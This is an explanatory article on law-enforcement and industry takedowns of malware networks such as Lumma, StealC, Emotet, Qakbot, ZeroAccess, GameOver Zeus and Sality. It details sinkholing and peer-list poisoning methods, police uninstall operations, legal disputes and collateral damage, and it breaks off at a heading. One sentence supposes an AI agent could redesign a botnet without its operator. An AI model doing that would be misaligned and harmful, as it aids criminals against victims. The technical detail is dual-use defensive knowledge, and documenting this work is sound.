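Lumma was a malware service that hundreds of criminals used to steal passwords, financial data and cryptocurrency wallets. Microsoft found it on more than 394,000 Windows computers between March and May 2025. Its operators ran the network that received the stolen data for all their customers, so defenders could target that network instead of each customer separately.

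In May 2025, Microsoft, the U.S. Department of Justice, Europol, a Japanese cybercrime centre and several other companies together seized about 2,300 domains, redirected more than 1,300 of them to Microsoft's sinkholes, and shut down the marketplaces where criminals bought the service.

Lumma's infrastructure was growing again within weeks. MalwareTips' *Lumma infostealer malware returns after law enforcement disruption* reports that the security company Trend Micro saw activity return almost to its earlier level. The operators had hidden much of their traffic behind Cloudflare, an American company that helped with the takedown. They now relied more on other providers, especially Selectel in Russia, where an American court order has much less force.

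Ife and colleagues had seen similar behaviour after earlier takedowns, when the criminals moved their infrastructure or carried on operating. They used download records from 12 million users of Symantec's products to follow three malware operations, including the Dorkbot botnet, that authorities had targeted in late 2015.

Microsoft replies that disruption is "often continuous, not one-and-done", and that rebuilding costs criminals money and exposes them to more risk. The company has added Lumma to a programme that speeds up the removal of new domains and servers. Continued pressure sometimes works. In 2013, the operators of the ZeroAccess botnet gave up after Microsoft and European police kept tracing their new addresses. Such pressure has not yet ended Lumma, which regained some activity in the first half of 2026.

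### Microsoft, AI and the action of June 2026

The June 2026 action was part of Operation Endgame, a continuing police campaign against malware services. Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* reports that the action covered 326 servers and 142 domains in total. Police handled SocGholish, which spread through fake browser updates on hacked websites, and cleaned 14,971 of those sites. Microsoft targeted Amadey and StealC through its lawsuit.

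Unlike Lumma, Amadey and StealC had no central network. Customers installed the control software on their own servers. ESET, a security company that had tracked both programs for three years, grouped samples by their encryption keys, server addresses and other settings. It found 53 separate clusters using Amadey and 73 using StealC, often with just one or a few servers each. Disabling one cluster would have left the rest working, so the coalition tried to take down every server it knew about. Bitsight counts 47 domains and 182 IP addresses.

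Microsoft's investigators used its AI assistant, Copilot, for part of the work. Microsoft's *StealC and Amadey* (2026) describes four tasks:

- analysing what the functions in the malware did
- producing a script to decrypt hidden text and extract settings
- finding control server addresses written into the code
- helping to write software that checked whether those servers were active

Microsoft says that work that would have taken hours or days took minutes, and it credits AI with revealing that Amadey and StealC used the same infrastructure. That link allowed its lawyers to combine the cases under RICO.

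AI models do these tasks well, so a large saving in time is plausible. But Microsoft sells Copilot and has published no comparison with investigators who worked without it. Bitsight's own tracking had also linked Amadey and StealC by finding that they shared server addresses. Faster analysis did not remove the other delays. Two weeks passed between the sealed complaint and the public announcement, and the seizures took place in between.

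The results were modest. Microsoft had linked the two programs to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first half of May, and by 24 June it had identified and cut off about 18,000. These figures are not directly comparable, partly because StealC can delete itself after sending the stolen data. Cutting off the server also does not recover passwords that criminals have already copied, so victims need a warning in time to change them. Investigators recovered about 27 million stolen login credentials, which can help with those warnings.

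In *Peers Held, StealC Didn’t*, SpyCloud tries to separate the effect of the takedown from a decline that was already under way. SpyCloud, which collects stolen data from criminal sources and contributes to Operation Endgame, found that StealC infections had fallen by more than 90% between January and June. Newer rivals had appeared, and researchers had publicised embarrassing flaws in StealC's control software. After 24 June, average new infections fell further, from 389 a day to 162, while infections by rival programs held steady or grew.

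The contrast with StealC's rivals suggests that the takedown reduced its activity. The comparison may understate the effect, because the seizures began the week before 24 June and SpyCloud counted those days as part of the period before the takedown. But SpyCloud estimated that the operation had prevented only about 900 infections by 5 July, and total password theft did not fall.

StealC recovered from the seizure, although SpyCloud had thought it might never do so. In October, Ahmed (2026) reported in *StealC Malware Returns as Stadia RAT After Operation Endgame Takedown* that StealC's seller was offering a new program with reused code. In November, police dismantled more than 100 servers in a rebuilt StealC network but made no arrests, according to Martin (2026) in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*.

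### Collateral damage

A planned seizure is kept secret so that operators can't escape, but this also prevents innocent people from objecting beforehand. Researchers complained about this after the Citadel case. Roman Hüssy, who ran the Swiss malware-tracking project abuse.ch, found that Microsoft had seized more than 300 domains he was already using as sinkholes. He estimated that researchers had controlled about 1,000 of the roughly 4,000 seized domains. The researchers' domains posed no threat, and seizing them interrupted the data that abuse.ch supplied for warning the owners of infected networks.

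A much larger mistake followed in June 2014. No-IP, an American company, provides dynamic DNS, which gives a computer a fixed name even when its internet address changes. People use it to reach devices such as home cameras and small servers. Criminals were using some No-IP names to control two families of malware, Bladabindi and Jenxcus, which Microsoft had detected more than 7.4 million times in a year. A court gave Microsoft control of 23 of No-IP's domains without hearing from No-IP first.

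Many customers had hostnames under each domain. Microsoft planned to block only the criminals' hostnames, but the filtering failed, and No-IP said that millions of innocent users lost service. No-IP also said it would have blocked the criminals' hostnames itself if Microsoft had asked. Microsoft blamed a technical error for the outage, which its official history of the action does not mention. It returned the domains within days and settled the case, accepting that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals.

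Microsoft defends such seizures on the grounds that they stop crimes in progress and help victims clean their computers. That is a good argument for seizing a server that only criminals use, but a much weaker one for seizing a shared service whose owner is known and willing to help, because asking the owner need not alert the criminals. Microsoft had already benefited from such cooperation in 2012, when its case against the Nitol botnet ended in a settlement with the operator of 3322.org, a Chinese service that hosted more than 70,000 malicious subdomains. The operator agreed to help block them.

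Some later operations took more care to avoid disrupting others. Bitsight, which ran its own Amadey sinkholes, took part in the action of June 2026 and could tell its partners which domains to leave alone. In the Trickbot case, internet providers tried to clean the infected routers without cutting off the households and businesses that relied on them. This took longer than disabling conventional servers. By 18 October, Microsoft had disabled all 62 of those servers, but all seven of the original devices were still awaiting shutdown.

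## What happened when police removed Emotet and Qakbot from victims' machines?

Microsoft's court orders took servers away from criminals but left the malware on victims' computers. Police have gone further by taking over a botnet's control channel and using it to stop or delete the malware. Malware authors usually include commands to update or shut down the program, so whoever controls the channel can use these commands on every infected machine that is switched on, without knowing who owns the machines.

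It is hard to get bots to accept commands from anyone other than their operators. The Conficker coalition could not send a removal program because it lacked the key to sign one. Coreflood, the first botnet that U.S. authorities stopped by sending commands to its bots, did not verify who sent them. To send commands to the Emotet and Qakbot bots, police first had to gain access to the operators' servers.

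### Coreflood and the first remote stop command

Coreflood recorded keystrokes to steal passwords and financial information, and by 2010 it had infected more than two million computers. On 12 April 2011, U.S. authorities seized five of its control servers and replaced them with two of their own. When an infected computer in the United States contacted one of the replacements, the server sent back a command for Coreflood to stop running. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) explains that this worked because the botnet was old. Many newer botnets accept a command only with proof that it comes from the operators.

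According to iTnews' *Offensive action against botnets*, the U.S. government had never before remotely altered an infected computer, at least in public. Dutch and Armenian authorities had already done so to disable the Bredolab botnet.

The order did not delete Coreflood, which started again whenever somebody restarted the computer. The substitute server then had to stop it again, so the government needed the court's permission for as long as machines stayed infected.

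The US Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) measures the effect of the stop command sent to Coreflood by counting the messages that infected computers sent to the substitute servers each day. Between 13 and 22 April, the number from the United States fell by nearly 90%. The number from other countries, where the government sent no stop command, fell by more than 75%, so most of the decline probably had other causes. Without its servers, Coreflood could not update itself to evade antivirus software, and security companies caught up with the latest version. The FBI and internet providers were also warning the owners of infected computers. Part of the fall may only reflect computers that were switched off, because 22 April was Good Friday.

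The stop command did more to limit harm in the meantime. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the program was no longer running, staff could concentrate on repairs instead of rushing to stop data loss.

Prosecutors had relied on a civil injunction, much as Microsoft did in its cases. A criminal search warrant would have been awkward because a judge could usually authorise searches only within one district, and a botnet's victims are spread across many. Wilde and Landi trace the change in this rule to a 2015 investigation in which the FBI took over a child abuse website for two weeks and planted tracking software on more than 1,300 visitors' devices. Some suspects later argued successfully that the warrant did not apply outside the issuing judge's district. The Justice Department lobbied to amend Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure,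 and since late 2016 a single warrant has been able to cover hacked computers in five or more districts.

### How police took over Emotet

Emotet began in 2014 as a program that stole bank details. It spread through email, often in Word documents. Its operators later made money by letting other criminals install malware on the computers it had infected.

The operators controlled the infected computers through three layers of servers, which an FBI agent describes in the US Department of Justice's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021). The outer layer consisted mostly of hacked web servers whose owners suspected nothing. Each bot carried a list of dozens of these servers and tried to make contact about every fifteen minutes. The outer and middle layers mainly relayed encrypted messages to the innermost servers, which held the operators' control panels.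 Defenders who watched an infected computer could see only the outer layer, which the operators could replace by hacking more websites.

In the last week of January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of Emotet's infrastructure from the inside. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) reports that it had several hundred servers, and Security Affairs' *Bye Bye Emotet, law enforcement pushed the uninstall code via the botnet* reports at least 700.

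Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA, replaced the copy of Emotet on a captured server with a file of its own. Infected computers downloaded this file as a routine update. It changed the malware's encryption keys and replaced its list of servers with police servers, which recorded each computer's internet address and passed nothing on. Emotet's operators could no longer reach a computer that had received the file, even if they rebuilt their old servers.

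By 19 February, about 2,000 computers in the United States had received the file, or roughly 4% of the more than 45,000 that the FBI had listed as infected. To receive it, a computer had to be on and contact the right server. Owners had probably also cleaned or replaced some of the listed machines, since the records went back to April 2020.

The BKA said in April that it had redirected more than 50,000 systems worldwide. Police had linked Emotet to 1.6 million computers, but that total includes every machine infected at any point in almost ten months. *Emotet Redux* (2022), by the network company Lumen's research group, Black Lotus Labs, reports a more comparable figure, an average of 40,000 active bots a day around 2019. If the network was about that size in January 2021, the BKA may have captured most of the still-active machines.

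The police file also contained a timer. At 1 p.m. on 25 April, by each computer's own clock, it removed the entries that made Windows start Emotet. The BKA had waited three months to collect evidence and identify victims, so that the victims could clean their systems completely. The delay made sense because the police file did not remove ransomware or password stealers that had arrived through Emotet, and once Emotet stopped contacting the police servers, the police could no longer use those connections to identify computers that needed checking.

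The operation can't have removed Emotet from computers that never downloaded the police's uninstall file, although SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that it removed all remaining Emotet malware worldwide. But the botnet itself had stopped working. B2B Cyber Security's *Emotet takedown has an impact* reports that the German security company G DATA saw activity fall to almost nothing after 27 January.

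### Emotet's return through Trickbot

On the evening of 14 November 2021, analysts writing for the security blog cyber.wtf (2021) noticed Trickbot installing a new program on computers it had infected. Their systems identified the program as Emotet, and it seemed to have been compiled just before it was sent out. By the next day Emotet was sending spam again, according to a timeline from Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team.

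Trickbot had survived Microsoft's action the year before, and it gave Emotet's operators computers that somebody else had already infected. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point had counted more than 140,000 Trickbot victims since that action.

Estimates of the revived network's size differ. Check Point put Emotet's activity in late 2021 at no less than half its January 2021 level. Black Lotus Labs, which counted machines, found about 130,000 bots in 179 countries between November and early March. That is 8% of the earlier 1.6 million, and the shorter period explains only part of the difference. The operators also had only about 200 control servers in nearly four months, compared with more than 300 in a single month of 2019. Both estimates could be right, since a small botnet can send a lot of spam, but the machine count better indicates how much of the network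 the operators had rebuilt.

### The operation against Qakbot

Qakbot's administrators also sold access to infected computers to other criminals, including the ransomware groups Conti, REvil and Black Basta. The FBI got into computers the administrators used and found records of their fees from about $58 million in ransoms between October 2021 and April 2023.

The botnet had three layers, like Emotet, but its outer layer consisted of victims' own computers, on which the operators had installed an extra module for relaying messages. In a warrant application dated 21 August, the US Department of Justice (2023) sets out how the FBI would turn these relays against the botnet:

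1. Identify the computers that were currently acting as relays.
2. Use Qakbot's own commands and encryption keys to make each relay install a substitute module written by the FBI. The new module had a different key, which locked the operators out.
3. Tell the relays to send all traffic to an FBI server instead of the operators' servers.
4. When other infected computers checked in, which they did every one to four minutes, instruct them to download an uninstaller.

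Researchers at Secureworks saw the botnet begin sending the shutdown code at 23:27 UTC on 25 August, according to Sophos' *Law Enforcement Takes Down Qakbot*. Latvian police took down servers the same day.

The FBI had identified about 700,000 infected computers worldwide, including 200,000 in the United States. These figures cover machines that had an active infection at some time between September 2022 and June 2023, though they are often quoted as the scale of the cleanup. The U.S. Department of Justice did not say in its announcement how many ran the uninstaller. As with Emotet, the uninstaller left any other malware in place.

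The authorities also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. One victim in the FBI's records paid a ransom of about $100,000, and roughly $48,000 of it went to Qakbot's administrators. If that share was typical, the administrators earned around $28 million from the ransoms in the records, and the seizure amounted to less than a third of that.

Qakbot returned three months after the seizures, Lyons reported in The Register, although Martin Estrada, the U.S. attorney in charge of the case, had said they would prevent that. Police acted against it again in May 2025, in the same round of Operation Endgame that targeted Trickbot.

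### Why both groups could start again

Emotet came back by infecting new computers, not through ones that the police had missed. Black Lotus Labs saw control servers running steadily from November but few bots until the middle of January. If thousands of old bots had reconnected, the network would have been large from the first day of its return. Because the operators rebuilt it with new victims, even a perfect cleanup in April would not have stopped them.

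Losing their servers did not stop the operators either. They set up new ones and replaced the old encryption with a different scheme. This took time and money, but they still had the program's source code and knew how to run the business.

In January 2021, Ukrainian police raided a residence and identified two Ukrainians who had taken part in Emotet, according to OCCRP's *Europol* (2021). Wilde and Landi write that the coalition arrested several members of the group. Its alleged leader, known as "Odd", was not among them, and SC Media's *More info on Emotet leader sought by international operation* reports that police were still asking the public for information about him in 2024.

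But Emotet's operators had been free for ten months before they returned, so their freedom does not explain the timing. Binary Defense, a security company, relays an explanation from AdvIntel, which tracks criminal groups. According to AdvIntel, former members of the Ryuk ransomware group, a major customer of both Emotet and Trickbot, persuaded Emotet's former operators to rebuild the service from their existing code. Ransomware gangs needed access to many victims, and nobody had replaced Emotet in supplying it. This is one company's account of private dealings between criminals, but it is consistent with Trickbot delivering the first new copies of Emotet.

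Qakbot's operators did not need a botnet to continue their attacks. In August 2023, officials declined to tell The Record whether they had arrested anyone. Prosecutors charged the alleged leader, a Russian named Rustam Gallyamov, in May 2025, almost two years after the takedown, and announced no arrest. The US Department of Justice's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme* alleges that after the takedown, the group flooded employees' inboxes with unwanted email and then tricked them into granting access to their companies' systems, and that it was still doing this in January 2025. If the charges are accurate, the revived Qakbot was probably a minor part of the group's work, and the takedown changed the group's methods but did not end its attacks.

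Qakbot's customers kept their own malware and organisations because the operation targeted only the service that had supplied them with access. They could look for another supplier, as Ryuk's former members had done after Emotet disappeared.

### The dispute over consent

Most owners of infected computers found out only afterwards, if at all, that police had changed their software. The U.S. government had been more careful with Coreflood in 2011. It stopped the malware without asking the computers' owners, but would uninstall it only for organisations that agreed in writing. It also sent commands only to computers in the United States and gave foreign police the addresses of infected machines in their countries. By 2023, the FBI was sending an uninstaller to Qakbot victims around the world without asking them.

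Police have practical reasons to remove malware without asking owners first. Owners who don't know about an infection cannot agree to its removal, and telling hundreds of thousands of them in advance would also warn the operators. Warning owners and asking them to act also tends to fail, as it did with Conficker. A legal expert quoted by Wilde and Landi compares such malware to armed bombs that a criminal gang has hidden on private property. Police who knew where the bombs were would not wait for each owner's permission to remove them.

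Critics have questioned the legal basis for these operations. Soon after the Coreflood operation, some security specialists asked how the Justice Department could alter people's computers without breaking the law against unauthorised access. A court order partly resolves this, but search warrants are meant for collecting evidence, and removing malware is closer to a repair. To address this mismatch, the Emotet and Qakbot warrants authorised agents to "seize or copy" the encryption keys and server lists on each computer, which the police software then replaced. Some legal scholars accept that governments should remove malware but think this stretches a warrant too far. Others note that Rule 41 is only a rule of procedure, so the practice might not survive a court challenge unless Congress passes a law to support it.

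A U.S. warrant also does not cover computers in other countries, so the Qakbot warrant applied only to machines in the United States. The same uninstaller went to victims elsewhere. In the Emotet case, by contrast, German police had placed the file that American computers downloaded. The FBI told the judge that it wanted a warrant "out of an abundance of caution", in case a court later decided that it had acted jointly with the German police.

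In 2021 the security company ImmuniWeb warned that removing malware could harm a computer with an unusual configuration, and that hostile states might disguise attacks as cleanup campaigns. Researchers at Malwarebytes found a small mistake in the Emotet uninstaller, which tried to move the malware file to another folder and failed. This did no harm because the malware could no longer start by itself, but it showed that police code can have bugs.

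The warrants contained safeguards against these risks:

- The police software could change only the malware and its settings, and could not collect the contents of files or messages.
- The police servers could record a computer's internet address in order to notify its owner, but U.S. authorities needed a separate court order to do so on American servers.
- Each warrant lasted at most 14 days. The FBI had already used three for Emotet by late February 2021 and had to apply for a fourth.
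- In the Qakbot case, the FBI could delay telling owners for 30 days after the operation, and had to ask the court if it needed longer.

The FBI also told the judge in the Qakbot case that it had tested its software extensively and reviewed the source code. A review by outsiders is more reassuring, and the FBI arranged one in 2021 before deleting web shells from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange servers. Web shells are small programs that let hackers back into a server. The security writer Roger Grimes argues in SecurityInfoWatch's *Fed takedowns continue to frustrate cybercriminals* (2023) that police have every reason to be careful, because one serious mistake could prevent them from getting approval for later operations. He is probably right about the incentive, but it does not help an owner whose computer stops working. Wilde and Landi found it unclear whether a government would have to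 pay for the damage.

### From criminals to state hackers

Several later removals targeted malware that governments use for spying or sabotage. In 2022, the FBI deleted Cyclops Blink, which it linked to Russian military intelligence, from infected network devices. It also blocked remote access to the devices' administrative controls, a change the owners could reverse. This closed the route the hackers had used to get in. Police couldn't do the same for Emotet or Qakbot, because both arrived by email and could reinfect a machine if its user clicked on another malicious message. In 2023, the FBI disabled Snake, a Russian espionage program, by triggering its self-destruct command.

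In January 2025, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX from more than 4,200 computers in the United States. The department attributed this version of the malware to hackers working for the Chinese government. The French security company Sekoia had taken over an abandoned control server and found a way to order infected machines to delete PlugX. Sekoia let the authorities in each country decide whether to use the command on machines there. This avoided the problem of one country's police altering computers in another, although the individual owners still had no say.

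## How can a botnet with no central server be disabled?

Police reached the computers infected with Emotet and Qakbot by getting into the operators' servers. A peer-to-peer botnet may have no such server, because its machines pass orders to one another. Each machine keeps a list of other infected machines, called its peers, and regularly asks them for new orders and the addresses of more peers.

Any computer can join a botnet with no central server, so most operators sign their orders with a private key, as Conficker's creators did. The operators of Storm, an early peer-to-peer botnet, didn't sign theirs, and in 2008 researchers showed that anybody could make its machines run any program. By November 2012, all eleven active botnets that Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues (2013) studied in *SoK: P2PWNED* accepted only signed orders.

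The machines most useful to the operator are the minority that can be reached from the public internet, because they keep the rest connected. Home routers and company firewalls usually stop outsiders from contacting the computers behind them, so these computers can request orders but cannot receive requests from other machines. Such computers made up most of the addresses that Rossow and colleagues found in nearly every network.

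Seizing the reachable machines one by one achieves little. Suppose each machine lists 50 reachable peers chosen at random, about as many as a machine in the GameOver Zeus botnet collected. If police seize a fraction $f$ of all reachable machines, a machine loses every contact with probability $f^{50}$. Even if police seized 90% of them, only $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, of machines would lose every contact. The other 99.5% would still have a working peer and could use it to refill their lists.

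Many of these botnets also use ordinary servers, for example to collect stolen passwords. Shutting down these servers usually has little effect, because the operator can send the bots new server addresses through the peer-to-peer network.

### Filling the lists with false addresses

Defenders cannot forge signed orders, but they can add false entries to the address lists that infected machines share. They join the network, behave like infected machines and pass on the addresses of their own servers, called sinkholes. To check that a peer is genuine, the machines would need a central authority that all of them trust, and operators choose a peer-to-peer design to avoid having a centre.

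Defenders first need a map of the network. A crawler is a program that requests an infected machine's list of other infected machines, then contacts those machines and requests their lists, repeating the process to find more. It cannot contact machines behind routers and may never detect them. A sensor is a computer that defenders add to the network so that infected machines will contact it. Over one day in November 2012, Rossow and colleagues found 22,351 internet addresses on the larger of two Sality networks with a crawler and 912,090 with a sensor.

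The next step is to replace the entries in the machines' lists. Let $L(v)$ be the list held by machine $v$, $R$ the set of reachable infected machines, and $S$ the set of sinkholes. The attack is complete when, for every infected machine $v$ that is online,

$$
L(v) \cap S \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad L(v) \cap R = \varnothing .
$$

Each machine's peer list then contains at least one sinkhole and no reachable infected machine. The machine would still run a command signed with the operator's key, but it has no way to receive one.

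Infected machines keep lists of each other's addresses, and defenders have to clear those lists across the whole network at about the same time. When Rossow and colleagues emptied the list of a single reachable machine, it soon recovered because other infected machines still had its address and contacted it. A machine behind a router could stay isolated indefinitely unless it had another way to reconnect.

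Defenders could also fill the bots' peer lists with dead addresses. The operator would then have no sinkhole to attack, but the defenders could no longer see which machines were infected or warn their owners. Rossow and colleagues recommend this only as a last resort.

Many botnets have a backup channel, which a machine uses when its peers stop responding or its updates stop arriving. Isolating the machines activates this channel, so defenders have to block it at the same time or keep the machines from detecting the disruption. Machines in the Kelihos spam botnet turned to backup domains only if they could not reach any peer, and sinkholes prevented this by continuing to respond.

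### Which networks the researchers could disable

Rossow and colleagues reverse-engineered the malware of all four active families and tested prototype attacks on the live networks. The results depended on how each machine selected which addresses to keep.

| Botnet family | How much of a machine's list defenders could replace | Backup channel | Prospects for a lasting takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
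| Kelihos | All of it at once, because machines preferred recently active peers | Domains leading to other infected machines | Good |
| ZeroAccess | All of it, because machines kept the 256 entries with the newest timestamps | None built in | Good, given time |
| GameOver Zeus | Up to ten entries per message | Fixed addresses, then 1,000 generated domains a week | Poor unless registries also blocked the domains |
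| Sality | One entry at a time, and only on reachable machines | None built in | Poor |

Sality was hard to attack because its machines kept a reputation score for each peer. The score rose when a peer responded correctly and fell when it failed to respond, and new peers could replace only entries with low scores. The researchers' sinkholes earned high scores by following Sality's protocol exactly, but they could not easily replace established peers.

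Operators sometimes kept a botnet going despite its weak protocol by rebuilding it after a takedown. Defenders sinkholed the first version of Kelihos in September 2011 and the second in March 2012, and a third was soon running on much the same design. Andriesse, in *Anatomy of a Massive P2P Botnet Takedown*, calls the operators' strategy "disposable botnets". Losing a network did not stop them because they could quickly infect enough machines to build another.

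### ZeroAccess changed before defenders could finish

ZeroAccess controlled about 1.9 million computers on a typical day and made money mainly by faking clicks on advertisements. The security company Symantec found a way to sinkhole it and simulated and tested the plan from April to June 2013, according to conference slides by Gibb (2013). On 29 June, before Symantec had begun sinkholing, the operators sent new peer-to-peer code to one of the botnet's two main networks.

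The new code gave each machine a second list with room for about 16 million addresses, so defenders could no longer isolate a machine by replacing a few hundred entries. The code also dropped one message type and changed how machines communicated with their peers. About 900,000 machines remained open to attack.

With the update spreading, Symantec decided it had to "start our operations now or risk losing the initiative", SecurityWeek reports. Its attack began in mid-July and cut off more than half a million machines. That was probably most of the machines that had not received the update, but only a little over a quarter of the whole botnet.

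The operators may have learned of the weakness from the researchers. In May 2013, Rossow and colleagues had presented their paper, which described replacing the address lists in the newer version of ZeroAccess as "almost trivial". They had left out details that they thought would help operators strengthen their botnets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Takes Down a Sizeable Chunk of the ZeroAccess Botnet* quotes Symantec's suggestion that the publication may have prompted the update, and the timing fits.

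In December 2013, Microsoft attacked the servers behind the click fraud instead. Microsoft (2013) announced that a Texas court had ordered traffic blocked between computers in the United States and 18 internet addresses, and that the company had taken over 49 domains. Police in Latvia, Luxembourg, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Germany searched and seized servers at those addresses.

The peer-to-peer network still worked, so the operators could tell the bots to use other servers. Within a day they sent a new configuration file to the roughly two million machines still infected, and the click fraud briefly returned, according to Krebs on Security (2013). German police then tracked down the new addresses, and the operators responded with one more update, which contained the words "WHITE FLAG". Microsoft's *ZeroAccess criminals wave white flag* interprets this as surrender. Since the operators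 sent the message as an update, they could evidently still give the bots orders when they stopped.

### GameOver Zeus lost its backup channel too

GameOver Zeus, a peer-to-peer version of the Zeus malware that stole online banking passwords, was much harder to sinkhole than ZeroAccess. Infected machines automatically blocked any address that contacted them too often, which forced defenders to work slowly. The machines also had two backups. A machine that received no update for seven days tried a set of fixed addresses, and if that failed, it used a domain generation algorithm to find a new list of peers.

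Rossow and colleagues had concluded that defenders would need to attack the peer-to-peer network and get several domain registries to act together. Operation Tovar followed this plan in 2014. CrowdStrike, which took part, describes three coordinated actions:

- Analysts predicted the backup domains, as others had done for Conficker, so that defenders could sinkhole them.
- Defenders spread a list of peers that kept the operators from adding new ones and directed infected machines to a sinkhole.
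- They disrupted the operators' own servers, to keep them from regaining control during the first few hours.

GameOver Zeus generated a manageable number of domains. At the rate measured in 2012, it produced about 52,000 a year, roughly as many as Conficker's version C produced in a day. Defenders also knew from the seven-day rule when isolated machines would start trying these domains.

If defenders had attacked only the peer-to-peer network, the operators could have regained control within about a week. Blocking only the domains would not have affected the main channel. Infected machines were still contacting sinkholes in late 2014, when Asghari and colleagues compared them with the remaining Conficker infections. This suggests that defenders had kept control of at least part of the network for several months.

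### The Sality operation

The Sality botnet had used peer-to-peer networks since 2008, and Rossow and colleagues considered it "extremely resilient" to sinkholing. One of them, Tillmann Werner, worked at CrowdStrike, which disrupted the botnet on 31 August 2026. According to The Record, Werner told Reuters that it was the company's most complex botnet takedown ever.

Nearly all of Sality's decline came before the takedown. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026) relays Europol's statement that Sality controlled up to one million machines at its peak and that investigators had linked it to more than 11 million internet addresses. CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* points out that neither figure measures how many machines the operator controlled in August 2026. CrowdStrike put that number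 at more than 15,000, about 1.5% of the peak.

That decline was uneven. CrowdStrike's *Who is Salty Spider (Sality)?* reports that the botnet grew considerably from the summer of 2017, when it began to exploit a Windows vulnerability called EternalBlue. Europol began supporting work against Sality's infrastructure the same year. In the last weeks before the operation, the partners coordinated their actions in weekly calls.

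CrowdStrike and the Shadowserver Foundation worked with the FBI, the US Defense Department's criminal investigators, and police in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, with support from Europol and Eurojust. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes how the technical work exploited a routine that had made the network reliable. Every 40 minutes, each infected machine checked whether the peers on its list were still online and removed those that repeatedly failed to respond.

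CrowdStrike manipulated these checks to make the machines discard genuine peers, then put sinkholes in their place. It began with the super peers, which relayed orders to the rest. CrowdStrike could not contact machines behind routers directly, so it waited for them to contact a sinkhole during their regular checks and then cleared their peer lists.

In 2013, Rossow and colleagues found one way to disable an entry with a high reputation. A forged message could change the port number stored with a peer's address, so that the infected machine contacted the right computer but got no response. CrowdStrike does not say whether it used this method in 2026. It did overcome the limitation that had stopped the researchers with machines behind routers, by letting those machines make the first contact.

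Isolating the machines did not immediately stop new malware from reaching them, because each already had a list of web addresses from which to download programs. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that U.S. authorities seized Sality-linked domains, while the three European countries acted against others. These actions left the machines with nowhere to download from while the sinkholing spread through the network.

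Sality and the programs it had installed remain on the infected computers. EggJagger can probably still replace cryptocurrency addresses, since it does not need a new order for each theft. Infected files can also spread Sality to other computers without the operator's help. Defenders will probably have to keep the sinkholes running to catch machines infected this way, much as the Conficker coalition had to keep blocking domains.

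CrowdStrike reported that all infected machines were contacting its sinkholes after the operation, but its report covers only the first days. The Record wrote in early September that the operator might try to rebuild the botnet. A later count from the sinkholes would better show whether the machines have stayed isolated.

### Why the attacks needed fixed rules

In each successful attack, defenders knew how the malware would respond to their actions. Sality's machines trusted any computer that responded correctly, and GameOver Zeus waited seven days before it used its backup domains. GameOver Zeus's protection against sinkholes also followed a fixed rule, which was to block addresses that contacted its machines too often. Once Rossow and colleagues knew this, they could contact the machines less often to avoid being blocked.

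CrowdStrike argues that Sality's operator could not have changed the botnet's rules, because a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same program files and would have split the botnet in two. The 2012 measurements support this. The operator had released a version that fixed a serious flaw in how machines downloaded files, but it ran as a separate network with only about a tenth as many addresses as the older one.

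But CrowdStrike probably overstates how trapped the operator was. The botnet existed to install other programs, and one of those could have contained a new control channel. Rossow and colleagues warned of this and advised defenders to check everything a botnet had installed before trying to sinkhole it. The operator may have had little reason to redesign a network that took almost no work to run.

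ZeroAccess's operators redesigned their botnet, and one update protected about half of it from an attack that had taken months to prepare. An AI agent might be able to make such a change without an operator. Secrecy and speed matter more to defenders when the malware can change. A published weakness in Sality remained years later, but Symantec may have lost half of its targets within weeks of the ZeroAccess paper's publication.

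Operators can also add backup channels that are difficult to block. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* describes a botnet, disrupted in May 2026, that had four control channels. One stored the addresses of the botnet's control servers in transactions on the Solana blockchain, a public ledger whose entries nobody can delete. Defenders can read those addresses and try to shut down the servers, but the operators can publish a new address in another transaction.

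## How quickly did defenders act?

Within twelve weeks of Conficker's appearance, defenders had registered the domain names its machines would contact. Sality was 23 years old when CrowdStrike and its partners cut it off. Most of that difference isn't due to how fast defenders can work, because nobody was preparing to attack Sality for much of that time. A botnet's age at takedown therefore doesn't show how long the investigation took.

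A takedown has four stages. Defenders discover the malware and decide to attack its network, prepare, carry out the strike, and wait for it to take full effect.

### The stages of one operation

Participants in the Gameover Zeus operation have given dates for all four stages. The malware emerged around September 2011, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. Motherboard's *How the FBI Took Down the Botnet* reports that the FBI's Pittsburgh office came across it in June 2012, when it hit a small business. At the end of that year, investigators decided to go after the botnet as well as the people behind it, then spent 17 months preparing.

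The strike on the Gameover Zeus botnet began on 30 May 2014. Elliott Peterson, the FBI agent in charge, said his team had full control after "four or five" hours. In July, the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reported that all or nearly all active infected computers were contacting only the government's substitute server, and that cleanup had reduced infections by 31%. More than a year after the strike, Peterson put the number of infected machines at about 30,000, down from 300,000.

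Two of these dates are uncertain. According to an FBI text included in a keynote at the security conference Botconf (2014), the investigation began in September 2011, nine months earlier than Motherboard reported. Two researchers who helped plan the takedown told Krebs on Security (2014) that they could not tell when defenders gained control, because nobody can see an entire peer-to-peer network.

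The same researchers said the operators had not fought back, but Peterson described "a tense couple of hours" in which the botnet's leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, tried to regain control. Peterson's account is more detailed, and the researchers were withholding information in case the operators could still recover. But the four or five hours he gave were probably how long Bogachev could fight for control of the network, since reaching every infected machine would have taken longer. The Shadowserver Foundation described the takeover as still under way three days after it began.

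### Seven operations compared

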